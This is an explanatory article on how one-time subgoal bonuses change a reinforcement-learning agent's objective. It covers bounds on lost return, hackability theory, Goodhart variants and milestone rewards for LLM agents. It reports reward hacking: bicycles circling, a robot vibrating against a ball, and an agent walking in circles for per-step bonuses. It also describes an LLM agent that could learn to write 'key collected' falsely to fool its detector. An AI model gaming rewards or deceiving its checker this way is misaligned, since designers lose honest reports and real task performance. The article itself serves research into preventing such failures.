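# How one-time subgoal bonuses distort the objective of a reinforcement-learning agent

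## Subgoal bonuses, and why they are paid only once

A subgoal bonus is a small extra reward that the designer of a reinforcement-learning system adds for a detectable event on the way to a goal, such as picking up the key to a locked door. The event is called a *subgoal event*, though papers on language-model agents often call it a milestone. The bonus gives the learning program something to learn from long before it first completes the task. Designers often give it only the first time the event happens in an attempt, because programs that could collect such a reward repeatedly have learned to do that instead of completing the task.

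Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the *agent*, by reward and punishment, without telling it how to do the task. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. At each time step it received a description of its situation, the *state*, which consisted of the bicycle's lean, how that lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose an action, which was a twist of the handlebars or a shift of body weight. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state, and learning consists of improving the policy. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action; here the only reward was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The agent needed about 500 episodes,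 and so about 500 falls, before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

An agent does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all rewards in the episode, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.67 at the start if it arrives after 40 steps, and about 0.37 if it arrives after 100.

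The *true return* is the sum of the task's own rewards, and J is its expected value under a policy. When a designer adds bonuses, the agent trains on the *shaped return*, which is the true return plus the discounted bonuses. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, write the terms of the shaped return as γᵗ(Rₜ + Fₜ), where Rₜ is the original reward at step t and Fₜ is the added one. Adding F is generally called reward shaping.

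### Why a reward at the goal is hard to learn from

Rewards often arrive late, which makes it hard to tell which actions earned them. In Randløv's example, an agent turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again, and the bicycle falls. The punishment is a single number given after the whole sequence, so it doesn't identify which turn caused the fall.

Her cyclist fell in every early episode, so each attempt produced a signal. A distant goal is harder to learn to reach, because an agent that starts with more or less random actions may never get there. Until it does, every episode returns zero and no policy looks better than any other. Researchers call this kind of reward *sparse*.

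DoorKey is a standard small example. It belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of test worlds in which an agent moves over a grid of square cells. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the official description, the agent must pick up a key, use it to unlock a door, and then get to a green goal square. It sees a patch of seven by seven cells. Five actions have a use: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and "toggle", which works the door. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. Failure earns 0 and success earns

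1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed),

so a very quick success is worth nearly 1 and a success at the last moment 0.1. The key and the door earn nothing at all.

This matters more on larger grids. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on DoorKey for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. They measured how often the agents reached the real goal over the last 100 episodes of ten runs. With the plain reward, the agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid. The larger grid required the same steps in the same order, but the agent no longer completed them all by chance often enough to learn.

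A bonus breaks the long wait for a reward into shorter ones. The agent is far more likely to find the key by chance than to reach the key, the door and the goal in sequence. Once picking up the key is rewarded, the agent learns to fetch it and starts its random search from there. Wang and colleagues give +0.2 as a typical bonus for picking up the key, which is a fifth of the highest reward DoorKey itself gives and twice what it gives for a last-moment success. Hand-designed and hand-tuned rewards raised the success rate on the 8×8 grid to 100%. But in FourRooms, another MiniGrid world, where the agent only has to find its way through several rooms, hand-designed shaping lowered the success rate from 27.2% to 17.7%.

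### Two bonuses that the agent could collect again

The two best-known warnings about such rewards date from the late 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), a simulated cyclist had to balance and also drive to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the bicycle kept circling its starting point at a distance of 20 to 50 metres.

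Riding in circles earns reward because the agent is rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalised for moving away. If the goal is far off, half of each lap brings the bicycle closer and the other half takes it away again. On a circle with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, the approaching half moves it 40 to 100 metres toward the goal. A full lap returns the bicycle to where it started, so it can earn the same reward again.

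Later accounts have changed the story. Forbes and colleagues, for example, describe a robot that could collect infinite reward by moving in small circles near the goal. In the original, the circles were wide and lay around the start. The failure was therefore somewhat worse than the retelling suggests, since the agent had made hardly any progress toward the goal.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, so a step forward nets +2 and a step back −1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1, and the agent can always make one more such trip before finishing. The goal's reward gives the agent no reason to stop, because delay doesn't reduce it.

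*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) reports the other case, a soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball, which is useful in soccer. As Forbes and colleagues retell it, the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly, touching it again and again. This story has also changed in retelling. The textbook-style survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents it as something an agent *might* learn, touching and "untouching" the ball rather than trying to win. Ng and colleagues traced well-known failures like this to the form of the added reward, and proved that rewards of one particular form leave the best policy unchanged.

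Both failures need only a loop that pays. Suppose a designer of DoorKey gives 0.2 every time the door opens. The toggle action that opens the door also closes it, so the agent can stand in front of it and collect 0.2 every second step. A loop of k steps that pays b on each round is worth

b + γᵏb + γ²ᵏb + … = b ÷ (1 − γᵏ)

if it can go on indefinitely. With b = 0.2, k = 2 and γ = 0.99 this comes to about 10, while the goal pays at most 1 and ends the episode, which also ends the collecting. The designer could make the bonus smaller, but it would have to drop to roughly 0.02 before the loop stopped paying better than the goal, and a bonus that small gives much less guidance.

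Loops like this are easy to build by accident. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded every time it sweeps up trash, and so might dump the trash out in order to sweep it up again. More recently, Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude Haiku, write reward functions for DoorKey, and one of them gave +0.02 for every forward step. This is a *per-step bonus*, extra reward that the agent can collect again at every step or every visit. Collected at every step with their discount factor of 0.99, it adds up to as much as 0.02 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 2, twice the maximum reward for reaching the goal. An agent walking in circles collects less than that, because turning earns no bonus. The agent still walked in circles, and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes.

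### The flag

The usual remedy is to keep a one-bit *flag* for each subgoal event. The flag is 0 at the start of each episode. When the event happens, the reward program checks the flag. If it is 0, the program gives the bonus b and sets the flag to 1; if it is already 1, the program gives no bonus. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the reward function has a small data store for this purpose, which persists between steps and is cleared between episodes. Extra reward given under this rule is a *one-time bonus*.

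Repeating any of the loops above now earns no further bonus. Opening the DoorKey door earns 0.2 the first time, and opening it again earns nothing and uses up time. The soccer robot earns a bonus for only one touch. The bicycle is more awkward because "driving towards the goal" is not a single event. A designer would first have to divide the journey into events, such as coming within 500 metres of the goal for the first time, and then give each its own flag.

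Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. A one-time bonus breaks this rule if the flag is not part of the state. For example, if a soccer agent sees only where it and the ball are, its first touch earns the bonus but the same touch from the same position earns nothing the second time, so the reward depends on history and not just on position and action.

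An agent that cannot observe the flag gets contradictory evidence about the value of touching the ball. If half of its visits to a position come before the bonus is given and half after, its estimate for touching the ball settles around half the bonus, which is too low before the first touch and too high afterwards. A policy that depends only on positions also cannot represent "touch the ball once, then play on", because its input is the same before the first touch as before the second.

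Including the flag in what the agent observes fixes this, because "beside the ball, not yet paid" and "beside the ball, already paid" become different states, and the reward again depends only on the current state and action. According to Klassen, Ng and colleagues used an enlarged state of this kind in one of their test worlds, where the agent had to visit four numbered points in order before going to the goal and the state tracked how many it had visited. When four subgoals must be reached in a fixed order, tracking them takes only five values, from none reached to all four. If the agent can reach them in any order, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the number doubles with each further subgoal.

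Sometimes the environment's state already includes the flag. DoorKey encodes the door as open, closed or locked. The door starts out locked, so an agent that sees it closed but unlocked can infer that it has been opened and that the bonus has already been given. This works only while the door is within the agent's seven-by-seven view. Otherwise, the agent needs either memory or the flag as an extra input.

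### What one-time payment leaves open

Both stories illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Contact with the ball is a fair sign of good soccer as long as nobody plays for contact. In reinforcement learning this problem is called *reward hacking*, which means behaviour that scores well on the reward given but does worse on the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that went around in circles, and whose reward did not put finishing the race first. Forbes and colleagues point out that an agent that optimises the added reward at the expense of the true one can do arbitrarily badly at the real task.

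Repeated payments made these cases so extreme, and a flag prevents them. But the measure still differs from the goal, because the bonus remains part of the sum that the agent maximises. Wang and colleagues note that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which route the agent prefers.

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that moved through a city from one street panorama to the next and reached its goal when it came within 100 metres. Between 200 and 100 metres away, the agent earned early rewards that grew as it got closer, so a panorama 150 metres away gave half as much reward as the goal itself. To stop the agent from circling the goal to collect these rewards, the researchers let each panorama give its reward only once, and only if the agent was getting closer. This removed the incentive to circle, but a longer path could still earn slightly more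 than a shorter one, and the researchers counted only the rewards at the goal when making comparisons.

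## What a one-time bonus adds to the objective

Suppose a task has several subgoal events, and the designer gives a bonus bᵢ the first time event i happens in an episode. Let Tᵢ be the number of steps that have passed when it happens. Because the flag allows each bonus only once, event i adds bᵢγ^(Tᵢ) to the return, which is the bonus discounted for Tᵢ steps of delay. If the event never happens, Tᵢ is infinite and the term is zero.

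Averaging over episodes gives the expected shaped return of a policy π, written S(π) here:

S(π) = J(π) + b₁E[γ^(T₁)] + b₂E[γ^(T₂)] + …

J(π) is the expected true return, and E[…] is the average over the episodes the policy produces. Each average is the probability that the event happens, multiplied by the average discount at the time it happens. The agent therefore earns more by making the event more likely or making it happen sooner, and it can trade one for the other. With γ = 0.99, picking up a key after 15 steps in every episode earns 0.860 of the bonus. Picking it up after 5 steps in 90% of episodes earns almost the same, 0.856.

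The bonus terms do not depend on what happens after the event. An agent gets the same b whether it carries the key to the door or drops it on the next step.

### The most a bonus can cost

The formula puts a ceiling on the damage. Write B(π) for all the bonus terms together, so that S(π) = J(π) + B(π). Every discount lies between 0 and 1, so if no bonus is negative, B(π) lies between 0 and the sum of the bonuses. Now let π* be a policy with the highest true return and π₊ one with the highest shaped return. By definition π₊ does at least as well as π* on the shaped return:

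J(π₊) + B(π₊) ≥ J(π*) + B(π*)

Moving the terms around gives

J(π*) − J(π₊) ≤ B(π₊) − B(π*) ≤ b₁ + b₂ + …

An agent that maximises its shaped return thus loses at most the sum of the bonuses in true return. With a single bonus of 0.2 for the key, it loses at most 0.2. This limit holds in any environment, including ones where actions have random results. If some of the bonuses are penalties, the limit is the sum of the absolute values of all the bonuses and penalties. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy for the shaped return, and an agent that gets stuck at a worse policy can lose much more.

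The middle expression is often far smaller than the sum. In DoorKey the door is locked, so every route to the goal includes picking up the key, and π* earns the bonus too. The agent can gain more from the bonus only by picking up the key earlier than π* does. If π* picks it up at step 12 and the earliest possible step is 8, the difference in discounted bonus is 0.2 × (0.923 − 0.886), or about 0.007. A bonus for an event the agent could skip is much riskier, because π* may earn none of it.

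In general the limit can't be lowered. An agent might face a fork where one branch pays a bonus of 0.2 immediately and ends the episode, and the other leads to a goal worth slightly less than 0.2 after discounting. The agent takes the bonus and loses nearly 0.2 in goal reward.

That case can arise in practice because discounting reduces the value of distant goals. When γ = 0.99, a goal reward of 1 that arrives after 160 steps is worth only about 0.2 at the start. A bonus of a fifth of the goal reward, collected at the start, is then worth as much as the goal, and the limit no longer rules out an agent that takes the bonus and never goes to the goal.

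The same inequality implies that a small enough bonus cannot change the best route. Suppose moves in a gridworld always succeed and the shortest route to a goal reward of 1 takes 20 steps. The next-best result is to arrive after 21 steps, which lowers the true return by 0.008. If the bonuses add up to less than that, the best route stays the best wherever the designer puts them. The typical key bonus of 0.2 is about 24 times as large, so whether it changes the best route depends on the layout.

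A per-step bonus of c has a different ceiling, c ÷ (1 − γ), which came to 2 for Claude Haiku's reward of 0.02 per forward step. This per-step bonus is a tenth of the key bonus, but its ceiling is ten times as high. An agent that collected it at every step would need only 69 steps to match a goal reward of 1. The designer would have to cut the per-step bonus to 0.002 to lower its ceiling to 0.2. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 widens the gap, because 0.02 per step can then add up to 20, while the key bonus still can't add more than 0.2.

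For this reason, the size of the extra reward at any one step is a poor guide to the harm it can do. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) mentions earlier work that evaluates an altered reward by its largest difference from the true reward at any single step. For the key bonus that difference is 0.2, and someone who didn't know about the flag would have to assume the agent could receive the bonus at every step. The resulting limit is 20, which is a hundred times too high.

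### A detour that pays

For example, suppose the goal reward is 1, γ = 0.99, and the agent doesn't need the key to reach the goal. The direct route takes 20 steps, for a true return of 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. If the agent instead takes a detour, picking up the key at step 10 and reaching the goal at step 40, the true return is 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.669.

The detour lowers the true return by 0.818 − 0.669 = 0.149. It also earns a bonus b at step 10, which discounting reduces to 0.904b. With the bonus included, the detour therefore has the higher return when 0.904b exceeds 0.149, or when b is more than about 0.165.

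| Route | True return | Shaped return, b = 0.1 | Shaped return, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 20 steps | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| By way of the key, 40 steps | 0.669 | 0.759 | 0.850 |

A bonus of 0.1 is harmless here, but a bonus of 0.2 doubles the length of the journey. The agent reaches the goal on both routes, so the change doesn't show up in its success rate, which stays at 100%.

The threshold of 0.165 applies only to this layout. Suppose the goal is 100 steps further away on both routes, so that the direct route takes 120 steps and the detour 140, with the key still at step 10. The detour's 20 extra steps now reduce the return by less, because discounting has already removed most of the goal reward's value. The threshold falls to 0.060, so a bonus of 0.1 now makes the agent prefer the detour. Without discounting, both routes have a true return of 1, and any positive bonus makes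 the agent prefer the detour. Whether the shortest path remains the best one under subgoal rewards therefore depends on where the subgoals are as well as on b.

### A changed ranking below the best policy

With b = 0.1 the direct route remains the best policy, which is enough by one common standard. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes added rewards as preserving optimality if any behaviour that maximises the shaped reward also maximises the underlying one.

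Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much stricter standard. They consider a true reward and a *proxy*, meaning a reward that the designer uses in its place, and compare how the two rank every pair of policies. Two rewards with expected returns J₁ and J₂ are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

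If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. A tie under one of the rewards doesn't count as a disagreement.

The paper's first example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, this proxy reward is unhackable, because no choice of rooms has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower true reward. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 2.

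Skalse and colleagues consider all pairs of policies because training passes through many policies, may stop at any of them, and can't be relied on to find the best one. The bonus of 0.1 fails their test. An agent that skips the key and wastes 15 steps on the way to the goal arrives after 35 steps, so its true and shaped returns are both 0.703. The detour has a lower true return, 0.669, but a higher shaped return, 0.759. An agent that switches from the first policy to the second therefore raises its shaped return while getting worse at the task, even though neither policy is optimal by either measure.

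#### Why almost every bonus is hackable

Making the bonus smaller doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, only if one of them is *trivial*, giving every policy the same return, or the two are *equivalent*, ranking all policies in the same order.

Their argument is easiest to follow for policies with a memory, and the detour example can be used to illustrate it. Suppose the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of the episode and then either takes the direct route or stands still until time runs out. This policy never earns the bonus, so its true and shaped returns are the same, and adjusting the coin's weight can set them to any value between 0 and 0.818. An 82% chance of setting off matches the detour's true return of 0.669, and a 93% chance matches its shaped return of 0.759.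 With any chance in between, such as 87%, the coin-tossing policy has a higher true return than the detour but a lower shaped return. A smaller bonus brings the two percentages closer together, but they are equal only when the bonus is zero.

A policy that chooses by the current state alone can't pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. If it mixes "always go left" with "always go right" in a hallway, it chooses again at every step, and the agent wanders back and forth. The proof for these policies uses *visit counts*. A visit count is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, discounted by when it does so. The expected return is the sum of reward times visit count over all states and actions, so it is linear in the visit counts, and each reward has one direction in which the return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions,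 then any policy that gives every action some probability can be changed slightly to raise the return under one reward and lower it under the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem with a more general argument that doesn't require the return to be linear.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

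For a one-time bonus, equivalence requires the bonus term B(π) to be the same for every policy or to change in fixed proportion to the true return. A bonus for reaching the goal meets this condition because it only makes the goal reward larger, but a bonus for a key that the agent can pick up without going on to the goal does not. Laidlaw and colleagues summarise the theorem as allowing only multiples of the true reward. Strictly, it also allows an added reward that changes every policy's return by the same amount, as the shaping rewards of Ng and colleagues do.

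#### Which states the theorem covers

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, all reachable, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. A one-time bonus meets the last condition only if the state includes the flags. The theorem then applies to combinations of an ordinary state and a set of flags, and the first time the agent picks up the key is counted separately from later times. Combinations that can't occur have to be left out. In DoorKey with one flag for the key and one for opening the door, only three of the four flag settings are possible, since the agent can't open the locked door before it has held the key.

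If the agent can't observe the flags, it can only follow policies that act the same way before and after it receives a bonus. These are a small subset of all policies, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Skalse and colleagues show with small examples that some infinite sets of this kind contain unhackable pairs and others don't.

For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a true reward always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original statement: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The set of all deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, is finite. A small enough bonus is safe for this set, because a finite set has a smallest gap between two different true returns, and bonuses that add up to less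 than this gap can't reverse the ranking of any two policies. But the gap is tiny in a gridworld with long routes. Routes of 200 and 201 steps to a goal reward of 1 differ in return by only 0.0013, so a safe bonus there would hardly guide the agent.

#### How bad a reversal can be

So nearly every useful subgoal bonus is hackable, and calling one hackable is therefore only a weak warning. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that we can't tell from hackability whether the trained policy does good or harm.

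One remedy that Skalse and colleagues suggest is to count a reversal only if the true returns of the two policies differ by more than some tolerance ε. One-time bonuses do well by this standard. If the shaped return puts π above π′ while the true return puts it below, then the bonus must have made up the difference:

J(π′) − J(π) < B(π) − B(π′) ≤ b₁ + b₂ + …

If the bonuses reverse the ranking of two policies, the policies' true returns differ by at most the sum of the bonuses. With a single key bonus of 0.01, the rewards are still hackable, but a policy change that raises the shaped return can lower the true return by at most 0.01. The sum of the bonuses also limits the total loss of true return over many such changes, because the agent must collect more bonus to offset each loss. This holds from any starting policy, as long as the shaped return is no lower than it was at the start.

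### Why true return can rise and then fall

Hackability concerns pairs of policies and doesn't establish whether training will move from the better one to the worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses visit counts to explain why, in practice, an agent's true return often rises and then falls as it trains on a proxy, while the proxy return keeps rising.

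Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, with deterministic policies at its corners. Because return is linear in the visit counts, the direction in which it increases fastest for a given reward is the same everywhere in the solid.

Training typically starts in the interior of the polytope, with a policy that acts more or less at random, and moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If this direction is less than 90° from the one that raises the true return fastest, the true return rises too. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it can go no further in that direction, so it follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy return, which can lower the true return. The path turns again at each further face, and after each turn the proxy return rises more slowly for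 the distance covered, which makes a drop in true return more likely. Karwowski and colleagues prove this for steepest ascent, a method that always moves in the direction of fastest gain, and expect ordinary training algorithms to follow roughly similar paths.

The detour example could follow the same pattern with a key bonus of 0.2. At first the agent rarely reaches the goal, and learning to reach it raises both the shaped return and the true return. If the agent learns the direct route first, both are 0.818. It can then raise its shaped return further only by fetching the key on the way. As it shifts to that route, its shaped return rises to 0.850 while its true return falls to 0.669.

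Karwowski and colleagues tested how common such drops are in many small generated environments. These included gridworlds of up to 14×14 squares, some with a cliff to avoid, and branching trees and random worlds with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew a pair of random rewards, used one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and measured the true return. The true return dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. Drops were milder when the agent discounted the future more heavily.

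The figure shows that the effect isn't rare, but it is not an estimate for subgoal bonuses. The rewards were random, and the proxies ranged from near copies of the true reward to rewards almost unrelated to it. By contrast, a designer who adds 0.2 for a key changes the reward for one kind of event and leaves the goal reward alone.

#### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues also give a rule for stopping before the drop. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. After each update, the designer divides the gain in proxy return by the distance that the policy has moved in visit counts. Training stops just before the first update for which

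gain ÷ distance < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector),

where the length leaves out any part of the reward that no policy can affect. While the ratio is above this value, every true reward within the angle θ is still improving. Once it falls below, at least one possible true reward is getting worse.

In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops when most of the possible true rewards would have kept improving. If the real angle is larger than θ, the protection can fail completely.

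The geometry also applies to a one-time bonus once the state includes the flags. The bonus tilts the reward's direction away from the true one, and a smaller b tilts it less. The stopping rule is harder to justify, because it is meant for cases where nobody knows the true reward exactly. The designer of a subgoal bonus usually knows it, because it is the task's original reward. Measuring the true return during training and keeping the best policy found is simpler, and doesn't require the visit counts, which take a lot of computation in large environments.

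A one-time bonus also limits how far the true return can finally drop. If an agent ends up maximising the shaped return, its true return is below that of π* by at most the sum of the bonuses. No earlier policy can have a higher true return than π*, so the drop from the peak can't exceed that sum either. In the example, the limit is 0.2, or 24% of the best true return, and the actual drop is 0.149, or 18%.

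The difference between shaped and true return never exceeds the sum of the bonuses, so an agent with a shaped return of 0.85 and a single bonus of 0.2 must have a true return of at least 0.65. The best shaped return can go together with a true return of zero only when the bonuses add up to at least the discounted value of the goal. This bound is an advantage over many other proxies. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when one pushes a measure of a goal to extreme values, the effect on the goal depends on how the difference between the two is distributed. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the harm is slight. If very large differences are common enough, the best scores come mainly from errors in the measure, and pushing it higher damages the goal. In the worst case, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classes as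 strong, the goal falls to its minimum.

### Comparing with a starting policy

Later work by Laidlaw and colleagues compares policies with a *base policy* instead of ranking all policies. The base policy represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the reward. A proxy is considered reasonable if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking happens when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy's. In their traffic example, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do, but the correlation breaks down when an agent optimises speed alone.

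By this definition, whether a subgoal bonus causes reward hacking depends on how well the agent performed without it. If the base policy already takes the direct route, the bonus of 0.2 in the detour example causes reward hacking, since true return falls from 0.818 to 0.669. If the base policy hardly ever reaches the goal, the same detour is a large improvement. The second case is the usual one for subgoal bonuses. On the 8×8 DoorKey grid, for example, agents trained on the plain reward almost never succeeded.

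To prevent reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's visit counts move away from those of the base policy. The penalty can be weaker when the correlation is stronger. They prove that the penalised objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true return. In tests including traffic control, pandemic response and blood-sugar control, agents trained this way did better on the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Agents trained with this method had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues.

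These guarantees are of little use for subgoal bonuses at the start of training. The guarantee from Liu and colleagues covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy visits, and it weakens as the agent visits some of them much more often than the base policy did. A designer adds a bonus for the key because the agent doesn't yet reach the door or the goal. If the base policy never reaches the goal, the guarantee covers no policy that does. If the base policy reaches the goal once in a thousand episodes, the penalty for reaching it every time is very large.

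## When the rewarded event stops standing for progress

The bonus terms in the shaped return depend on Tᵢ, the step at which a subgoal event happens. The reward program relies on a *detector*, a piece of code or a second model that reports whether the event has happened, and gives the bonus at the first positive report. In practice, Tᵢ is therefore the step of that report, whether or not the report is true.

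In a gridworld, the detector that triggers the bonus for a key registers the key exactly when the agent has it, because it reads what the agent is carrying from the simulator's memory. When an agent operates a phone or shops on a website, there is usually no such variable for "has found the right product", so the detector has to work from text or screenshots, and it makes mistakes.

### From progress to payment

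The designer wants the agent to make progress, meaning to improve its chance of reaching the goal. To reward progress, the designer chooses an event that should improve that chance, builds a detector for the event, and writes a rule that turns detections into bonuses. Each step can break the connection between the bonus and progress.

A bonus rewards the wrong event if that event doesn't help the agent reach its goal. In DoorKey, picking up the key is always useful because the only key opens the only door. In a building with ten keys, most pick-ups would be useless. An event can also lose its value during training if the agent improves and finds a route that skips it. The agent can also undo the event within an episode, for example by dropping the key.

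A detector can miss an event or report one that didn't happen. Even a low rate of false reports can distort a one-time bonus, because a single false report triggers it. If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting the event at each step, it will do so at least once in 63% of episodes that last 100 steps. The flag limits the agent to one undeserved bonus, but it also prevents the agent from getting the bonus when it later picks up the real key.

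The bonus rule can fail even when the detector is right. A program might keep separate flags for "settings opened" and "settings page visible", which are the same event, and so give the bonus twice for it.

Most of these faults don't raise the limit on the damage, because that limit depends only on how much bonus reward the program can give in an episode. A useless event or a faulty detector leaves it unchanged, but a rule that gives the bonus repeatedly raises it.

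### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) separates four of them, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops the scheme. The subgoal examples below don't come from either text.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises because a measure contains noise, so choosing the highest score partly means selecting for luck. Suppose a designer looks for a good subgoal by checking which events occurred in successful trial runs. There are twenty candidate events, and none affects success. Each occurred in three runs, and every run had an even chance of success. For any one event, there is a 12.5% chance that all three runs succeeded. If we treat the events as independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one of the twenty occurred only in successful runs.

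*Extremal* Goodhart arises when a relationship that holds for ordinary behaviour fails at extreme values. Suppose the agent usually succeeds in runs where it gets the key early. Discounting makes an early key worth more, so training pushes the agent to get it as early as possible. The fastest way might be to jump off a ledge into the key room, from which the agent can't climb back to the door. If no ordinary run included that jump, the designer couldn't have seen the problem in the data.

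*Causal* Goodhart arises when the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, an environment might contain a key that opens no door on the route to the goal. Half of all runs explore thoroughly, and these find the key 80% of the time and reach the goal 60% of the time. The other half hurry, and do each 10% of the time. Runs that pick up the key then succeed 54% of the time and runs that don't succeed 19% of the time, so the key looks like a good subgoal. But if the designer rewards the key and every run fetches it, the overall success rate stays at 35%, unless looking for the key also teaches the agent to explore.

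*Adversarial* Goodhart arises when someone with a different goal can influence the measure. An agent in training can fill this role without being an opponent in the everyday sense. It learns whatever raises its shaped return, which can include misleading the detector. If the detector is a language model that uses the agent's written log to determine whether it has the key, the agent can learn to write "key collected" in an empty room. A perfect detector would prevent this, but the agent would still earn the bonus for actually picking up the useless key.

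### Where milestones come from

A language-model agent carries out a task by writing actions, such as clicks or commands. The basic training signal is an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the agent completes the task. Several systems from 2026 also reward milestones, which they obtain in quite different ways.

*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) describes ADMIRE, a system for training agents that operate an Android phone. Once the agent has completed a task, GPT-4o reduces the successful run to a short list of essential steps, or milestones, such as "Search button clicked". If a later run finds a better route, GPT-4o revises the list. A task has no milestones until the agent has completed it once, so the agent gets no bonus on the tasks where it most needs help. After 100 rounds of training, 83.8% of the tasks had a list, and by the end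 92.7% did.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a language model write the milestones in advance. In MiRA, the paper's training method for web agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the task and a screenshot of the first page, and splits the task into a fixed number of subgoals, typically four. If the task is to find out when the latest order will arrive, for example, the subgoals are to open the account page, go to the order history, find the latest order, and read its status and date.

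These subgoals are guesses about how an agent will complete the task, and Wang, Gooding and colleagues checked them against real attempts. Attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded at the task 79% of the time, but 40% of successful attempts had bypassed at least one subgoal. The share of subgoals completed was a better guide to success. Given one successful and one failed attempt, it ranked the successful one higher 84% of the time.

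The result is more reassuring because the agent in this test had already trained with MiRA, and training on the subgoals had not destroyed their link with success. But the researchers revised Gemini's instructions until the subgoals did well on this kind of check, so the figures probably overstate that link somewhat because of regressional Goodhart.

Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, use no second model at all. Their agent attempts each task eight times, and a program merges the attempts into a map of the situations they passed through. Every situation on a successful attempt, except the final one, is a candidate milestone. Its score is

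(success rate of attempts that visited it − success rate of all eight) + (share of successful attempts that visited it) + 0.25 × (how well connected it is on the map).

The program counts the first term as zero if it is negative. Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed, and a certain page is visited by three of the successful attempts and one of the failed ones. The page gets 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 for the first term and 0.75 for the second, for a total of 1.0 before connections are counted. The start page also gets 1.0, although all eight attempts pass through it and visiting it doesn't help predict success. The score therefore can't distinguish milestones from pages that every attempt visits.

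For this reason, Qian and colleagues add a second check of whether the step into a situation brought the agent closer to the goal, and whether attempts that took this step did better than those that took a different step from the same place. In one of their two test environments, a candidate without evidence of progress loses all its weight. The start page would normally fail this check because no step leads into it.

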